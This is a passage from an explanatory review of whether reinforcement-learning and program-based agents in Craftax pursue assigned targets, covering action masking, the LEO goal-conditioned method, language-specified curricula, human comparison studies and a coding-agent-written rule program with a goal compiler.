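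An agent that pursued targets would have the same difficulty if it didn't yet know what "descend" did, so this isn't evidence against pursuit. But it is a reason to be cautious when interpreting unusual tests, such as the one with the diamond on the far side of a lake. To cross, the agent has to place stone on water. If it has mostly learned that placing stone is a waste of time, it may stay on the shore even if it represents the diamond as its target.

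One way to prevent this is to block useless actions during training, which also produced the version of Craftax-Classic without lava deaths. A program checks the rules at every step and lets the agent choose only among actions that can do something useful. "Descend" then stays likely on staircases, but the agent comes to depend on the program. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed it after training, the memoryless agent's return in Craftax-Classic fell from 19.3 to −0.8, well below the 2.1 that Hafner measured for random play in the original game. The agent had never needed to learn when an action was useless, so until it died it presumably kept choosing actions that did nothing.

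They fixed most of this by also training the network to predict which actions would work. In the full game, their largest agent reached a return of 43.2 using its own predictions, compared with −0.9 for an agent trained with the program alone. The two agents had similar returns while the program was running, 48.8 and 45.6, so it was hard to tell from ordinary scores that one of them could not play without it.

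## Can an agent pursue a newly assigned target in an unseen world?

Some agents can pursue a newly assigned target in an unseen world, within limits. The best evidence comes from a written program rather than a trained neural network. Gallego gave the program sequences of tasks that had not been used to develop it, and it completed 71% of them in new worlds. Neural networks can also fetch different things on command in new worlds, but researchers have tested them there only on commands used in their training.

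### Why an ordinary agent can't be asked

An ordinary Crafter agent is rewarded for the same things in every episode and has no input that could give it a different target.

A goal-conditioned agent has a policy π(a | s, g), which gives the probability of taking action *a* in situation *s* when the target is *g*. During training, a program picks the target and rewards the agent only for reaching it. A researcher can then place the agent in the same world twice, with different targets, and see whether it behaves differently.

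Obeying a command doesn't prove that the agent pursues a target. An agent that knows 100 commands could have learned 100 sets of reflexes and use the command only to select one. A command it has never practised would be a better test. It also matters how often the agent would reach the target without the command, since agents collect plenty of wood whatever they are doing.

### One agent, 512 targets

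*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* defines 512 possible targets in Craftax and 136 in Craftax-Classic. Each target is a condition that a program can check from the agent's observation, such as holding exactly five wood, having a cow immediately to the left, or owning a stone pickaxe. Every episode has a new map, so a target can't be a particular place.

Suppose the agent's target is a diamond, but it mines two coal instead. A standard goal-conditioned agent learns only that it failed. An older technique, hindsight experience replay, relabels the episode as if the target had been two coal, so the agent can learn from a success. The new method, Learning Everything all at Once (LEO), uses every step to learn about all 512 targets.

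LEO does this by changing what the network outputs. The usual network takes a situation and a target and gives one value per action. LEO's network takes only the situation and produces a whole table of values, with a row for each target and a column for each action. When action *a* leads from situation *s* to *s′*, training reduces this error for every target *g* at once:

(R(s′, g) + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′, g) − Q(s, a, g))²

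Here R(s′, g) is 1 if the new situation satisfies *g* and 0 otherwise, and γ is the discount factor. When the agent mines its second coal, the row for "two coal" receives a reward, and the row for "three coal" can be updated to reflect that the agent is now closer. The agent chooses its actions using the row for its assigned target. Learning about all 512 targets slowed training by only 34% compared with learning about one. Relabelling every step separately for each target was 264 times slower than LEO.

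The drawback is that the network has to learn values for every target, even though the agent will use only one row. LEO did better than earlier methods on many hard targets but often worse on easy ones. The researchers therefore trained a second network alongside it, which takes the target as an input and outputs values for that target only. In one version, the agent acts on a weighted average of the two networks' values, with 30% of the weight on LEO.

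The two networks helped each other. LEO learned to collect one coal early but badly, and the second network learned from its occasional successes. The second network became much better at the task than LEO, although the same kind of network never learned it when trained alone. Another version, which used LEO to guide a PPO agent, performed best in the full game by a wide margin.

### What the agent can fetch

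These are success rates after a billion training steps, averaged over five runs. They come from the version that averages the two networks' values, so the PPO version may do better on some targets. Where the table shows a range, the target has four variants, one for each side of the agent.

| Target | Craftax-Classic | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Hold 1 wood | 100% | 100% |
| Hold 7 stone | 99% | 94% |
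| Hold 9 saplings | 98% | 98% |
| Own a stone pickaxe | 91% | 87% |
| Hold 1 coal | 98% | 57% |
| Stand next to iron | 95–96% | 22–24% |
| Hold 1 iron | 0% | 1% |
| Stand next to a diamond | 34–36% | 1–2% |
| Stand at the edge of the map | 77–82% | 0% |
| Enter the dungeon | not in the game | 20% |
| Hold 1 sapphire | not in the game | 1% |

Some of these results are good evidence that the command changes what the agent does. The ordinary reward gives an agent no reason to gather nine saplings or walk to the edge of the map, yet in Craftax-Classic this agent usually does either one when told to.

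Success on the wood and stone targets is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing its assigned target. An agent succeeds as soon as it holds the right amount, so one that always gathers nine wood would meet all nine wood targets, whichever one it was assigned. To rule this out, the researchers would need to measure how often the agent ends up with five wood when its target is something else.

The most revealing result is that the agent had a 0% success rate at holding one iron in Craftax-Classic, although it could get a stone pickaxe in 91% of attempts and stand next to iron in about 95%. An agent that could freely combine what it knew would get the pickaxe, walk to the iron and mine it. For comparison, Naderi and colleagues' ordinary agent collected iron in 93% of episodes after the same number of steps.

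The agent's training may explain part of this failure. Whenever the agent reached a target, it immediately got another one in the same world, so an agent sent to stand next to iron had no reason to mine it. Training also used only targets that the agent had already reached at least once. The failure therefore shows that an agent that can reach two targets separately may still be unable to combine them, but not that the agent has no targets.

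LEO was trained on all 512 targets, and it couldn't have handled a new one because its table has no row for a 513th. It also has no built-in knowledge of how targets relate to each other. In Craftax-Classic, success fell from 41% for five coal to 0% for six. Finding more coal takes longer, but such an abrupt drop suggests that the agent hadn't learned to treat six coal as five coal plus one.

These success rates also do not cover the test described earlier, in which an agent heading for a diamond is told to fetch coal. The agent often practices switching targets, but only after it has reached the previous one.

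### Targets in words

An agent that receives its target as a sentence could in principle understand commands it has never seen. In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) gave a Craftax agent 256 targets written as sentences, such as "Obtain a stone pickaxe or better." A language model converted each sentence into 512 numbers, which the policy took as input. Sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers, so what the agent learns about "Have at least 4 coal" might help it with a target of six coal.

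Nobody has yet tested whether the agent can follow new commands in this setting. The agent was trained and tested on the same 256 sentences, so its success rates measure how well it follows familiar commands on new maps.

The experiments show how hard it is to learn a distant target from its own reward alone. Pappalardo and colleagues trained some agents on a single target each: entering the dungeon, defeating a skeleton, holding 64 wood or placing a furnace. After about 1.5 billion steps, their success rate was zero on all four targets. An ordinary Crafter agent avoids this problem because the game also rewards many of the steps along the way.

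Practising other targets first made a large difference. Before training, a language model judged which targets would help the agent learn which others. The training program then favoured targets on which the agent's performance was changing and that the model had judged helpful for the final one. For the 64 wood target, the agent practised smaller amounts first. Average success reached 44% for the dungeon, 17% for the wood and 79% for the furnace, compared with 2%, 0% and 0% for a similar curriculum without the language model's judgments. The skeleton was easier, and both curricula ended with similar results on it.

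One version of the agent can also use a target it has learned as a step towards another. If its assigned target is a furnace, it can tell itself to gather stone. It then acts as if stone were its target for 32 steps before it resumes pursuing the furnace. It can only give itself targets that it reaches at least a third of the time.

With the full curriculum, this agent averaged a 31.3% success rate across all 256 targets. The version without such calls averaged about 13% after three billion steps, in a check with three training runs. The ability to reuse targets probably helped, though the two networks also receive the target in different ways. We can't tell from the success rate whether the agent uses one target as a means to another, such as calling for stone because it needs a furnace, or has just learned that certain calls tend to work in certain surroundings.

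### A third stone on a familiar map

Carvalho and colleagues tested how people pursue a new target on a familiar map. Two groups of about 100 people each played a simplified version of Craftax with a diamond, a sapphire and a ruby. On each of four maps, they learned to reach two of the stones and then had one attempt to fetch the third. Only one group knew in advance which stone this would be.

The players already had the tools they needed, and ordinary stone didn't block their way, so they only had to find a route. They saw the whole map as well as the usual small window during training, but only the window in the test. The third stone was always visible from near one of the first two, and players could reach it in two ways, the longer of which overlapped with a route they had learned.

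People succeeded consistently, and both groups reused the old route in about 67% of trials. That figure depends on how much overlap counts as reuse. Classifying the same kind of paths with a vision-language model gave a figure of about 64%.

The artificial agents saw only the small window throughout. These were their success rates with the third stone:

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned value function | 0% |
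| Successor features | 0% |
| Hindsight experience replay | 8.2% |
| Multitask Preplay | 97.5% |

The first method estimates how good each action is for each target, but the estimates are reliable only where the agent has experience. Successor features predict which objects the agent will come across. In a similar maze task, they could bring an agent close to a new target but couldn't guide it off the familiar path to reach the target. With hindsight replay, the agent learns only about things it has reached, and the third stone wasn't on its usual routes.

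Preplay, which uses a simulator to practise reaching targets it isn't currently pursuing, had a large advantage. During training it had information about which stones existed, and it could simulate walking to the third one with a perfect copy of the game, so the target was new only in the sense that the agent had never pursued it in the real game. As in the earlier experiment, it did no planning during the test. The result supports the idea that practising alternatives in advance makes an agent more flexible, but it doesn't show that the agent could work out how to reach a target missing from both its real and simulated practice.

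Preplay also reused the old route in 99.3% of trials, far more often than people did. People may sometimes have planned a new route during the test. Carvalho and colleagues didn't compare Preplay with planning methods in Craftax, because the ones they knew of need more information about the world than the agents had.

In one of their simpler maze experiments, people learned to reach some objects and then had to fetch another one after a shortcut had opened. They mostly followed the familiar route, which took 61 steps, even though the shortcut took 55. They clearly had the target in mind, since they fetched it. An agent that ignores a better route may therefore still be pursuing its target, so blocking a route would be a better test than opening a shortcut.

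### A program that remembers what it was doing

Gallego's policy is a program rather than a network, and was written by the coding agents GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic. The finished program plays without calling a language model. It receives the same kind of limited view as other Craftax agents and builds its own maps of the floors, including the ladders and resources it has found.

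It also keeps a stack of internal goals, each with conditions for starting, completing and abandoning it. If it runs short of food while exploring the ice realm, the second-to-last floor, it puts a food trip on top of the stack, goes back up to the fire realm, and then returns to explore the ice realm. An agent with no memory couldn't do this, because its observations in the fire realm wouldn't show what it had been doing one floor below.

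The coding agents improved the program by proposing changes and testing each one against the current version. Gallego changed the kind of feedback they received as the work went on. These are the results in the 2,048 held-out worlds:

| Stage | What the coding agents measured | Reached the last floor by the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| A | Results of complete episodes | 0.29% |
| B | How often the program got from each floor to the next | 10.45% |
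| C | Arrival at the last floor when play resumed from a saved situation | 15.09% |
| D | The same, but starting where an internal goal begins | 30.18% |
| E and further work on goals | Also the accuracy of the program's beliefs about the game | 50.49% |

Stage A stalled because the program almost never got far enough to show whether a change to its late-game behaviour helped. Stage B split the problem into floors. The chance of reaching the last floor is a product of eight probabilities:

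P(floor 8) = P(floor 1) × P(floor 2 | floor 1) × … × P(floor 8 | floor 7)

This shows where the program gets stuck, but improving one factor can lower a later one. Suppose one way of exploring a floor succeeds 90% of the time but leaves the agent so weak that it then has a 20% chance of reaching the end. Another succeeds 80% of the time and leaves it with a 50% chance. The second is better because the agent reaches the end 40% of the time (0.8 × 0.5) instead of 18% (0.9 × 0.2). In Stages C and D, changes were therefore judged by whether the agent eventually reached the last floor.

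Among 15 changes tested in one round, those that did more to help the agent reach the next floor tended to do less to help it reach the last one (a rank correlation of −0.71). One change to the early floors made the agent 1.85 percentage points less likely to reach floor 3 but 4.33 points more likely to reach floor 8. Another change halved the time the agent spent without water, but it sent the agent past guarded lakes and lowered its chance of reaching the last floor by 2.34 points.

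Gallego ran three controls to see whether this feedback was necessary. The first coding agent restarted from the end of stage A, knowing only the final objective. It soon thought of measuring each floor separately, but its program reached the last floor in 1.46% of worlds, compared with 4.74% after the equivalent round of the main project. The second restarted from the end of stage C without the framework of internal goals and reached 21.78%, compared with 28.08%. The third had the whole framework but no existing program. It never reached the last floor, so it had no arrivals to measure and couldn't tell which changes helped.

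These controls suggest that both the feedback and the order of the stages helped. But each was a single run, and Gallego introduced each new kind of feedback after seeing what had gone wrong before, so it is hard to say how much each stage contributed.

The version that reached the last floor in 50.49% of worlds beat the final boss in only 8.94%. Further work on the boss fight raised the second figure to 28.37% without changing how often the program reached that floor.

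The program's average return before the boss work was 167, or 74% of the maximum achievement reward. The best learned policies described earlier earn about a fifth of the maximum. But the comparison is uneven because the coding agents could read the game's source code. They knew every recipe, creature and rule from the start, while a reinforcement learning agent has to discover them by playing. They could also save and restore exact game states during development. The program itself has no access to hidden information when it plays.

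### Compiling a new task into a program

A program written to reach the last floor is of little use for a different goal, such as collecting six coal. Gallego therefore split the program into a fixed "machine" that contains general abilities, such as mapping, finding paths and crafting, and a list of rules that sets the strategy. The split program chose the same action as the original in all 15.6 million decisions that Gallego compared.

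The next step was a goal compiler, which takes a description of a task and writes new rules for the machine. A task has between two and eight stages, and each stage asks the agent either to reach a floor or to hold certain resources. It can also require the agent to keep a reserve for the rest of the task. One task was:

1. Reach floor 1.
2. Return to the surface.
3. Hold six coal, and keep at least two from then on.
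4. Reach floor 2.

The compiler turns this into a table of target floors and quantities, and adds a rule for how the machine works through it. The new rule ranks below the rules for survival, so the agent still deals with danger first. The compiler is an ordinary program, so a new task requires no further training and no language model.

Coding agents developed the compiler in five independent searches. Each search tried three versions on 16 training tasks of two to four stages, and Gallego picked the best version from each search using eight other tasks. Gallego then tested the five selected compilers on 48 new tasks, with 32 new worlds for each task, so the target and the world changed at the same time. A third of the new tasks had seven or eight stages, about twice as many as the longest training tasks.

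The compilers completed 71.3% of the tasks on average. The original program, which ignores the task and heads for the last floor, completed 32.4% by accident. This is the comparison that the LEO results lack. Adding a filter that stops the original program from spending its reserves raised its success to 36.2%. The gap between this version and the compilers grew with the length of the task:

| Stages in the task | Original program with the filter | Compiled program |
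|---|---|---|
| 2–4 | 57.0% | 74.9% |
| 5–6 | 34.2% | 71.8% |
| 7–8 | 17.4% | 67.2% |

A simple fixed controller, which goes to the next required floor or gathers the next required resource, had a success rate of only 36.9%. Having to keep resources in reserve can interfere with crafting, because an agent that must keep its coal can't use it to make an iron pickaxe. The compiled rules therefore have the agent gather extra material and adjust its route. Two-resource tasks were still the hardest, with a success rate of 61.1%, compared with 80.0% for travel-only tasks.

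Developing rules separately for each task worked no better than using general compilers. On 12 of the tasks, a coding agent that knew the task in advance and could practise it reached 65.6%, while the general compilers reached 69.5%. The difference is small and the coding agent ran only one search per task, but the compilers evidently lost little by not knowing the task beforehand.

The tasks were new combinations of familiar parts, limited to the first four floors and four common resources, and the program could already go much further. The task language can't express targets such as a defeated skeleton or a ripe plant, so the compiler couldn't accept them without more work.

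### Can a list of rules pursue a target?

The original rule program has 149 rules in order of priority. At each step, it goes down the list and follows the first rule that produces an action. Written this way, it looks a lot like the list of conditional responses in the reflex explanation.

Some of the rules may well be reflexes, especially those that respond to immediate danger. Others refer to a stored target. In the coal example, one rule compares the target floor with the agent's current floor and sends the agent up if it is too deep. Changing the target floor in the table makes the agent go somewhere else even when its surroundings are the same, so the agent is pursuing a target using only rules.

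An agent that follows rules can therefore pursue a target, but only if those rules depend on a stored representation of the target. The agent must also keep the target stored long enough to guide its behavior. The program can leave a floor to find food and then resume its search because the search stays on its stack.

It is less clear whether the program chooses actions *because* they lead to the target. It does so when it calculates a path to a ladder. Its safety filter also simulates up to eight steps ahead and blocks actions it predicts will be fatal. But the program has no general way to calculate that getting food now will improve its chances three floors later. The coding agents discovered this by testing, and the program follows the resulting rule. Reinforcement learning does something similar when it strengthens responses that led to reward, so a neural policy could also contain a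 mixture of stored targets, short calculations and fixed responses.

Researchers can inspect a program directly, so they don't have to infer the agent's target from its behaviour. To find out whether the agent would replace a lost pickaxe, they can search for the relevant rule, or change the inventory and trace which rule applies. This would take some effort, since the program has 149 rules and 152 supporting definitions.

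A program can also pursue a target flexibly while relying on fixed assumptions about how the world works. Gallego's machine contains the recipes that the coding agents read in the source code. In one of Mars's altered worlds, it would presumably keep looking for trees to get wood even if wood came from somewhere else.
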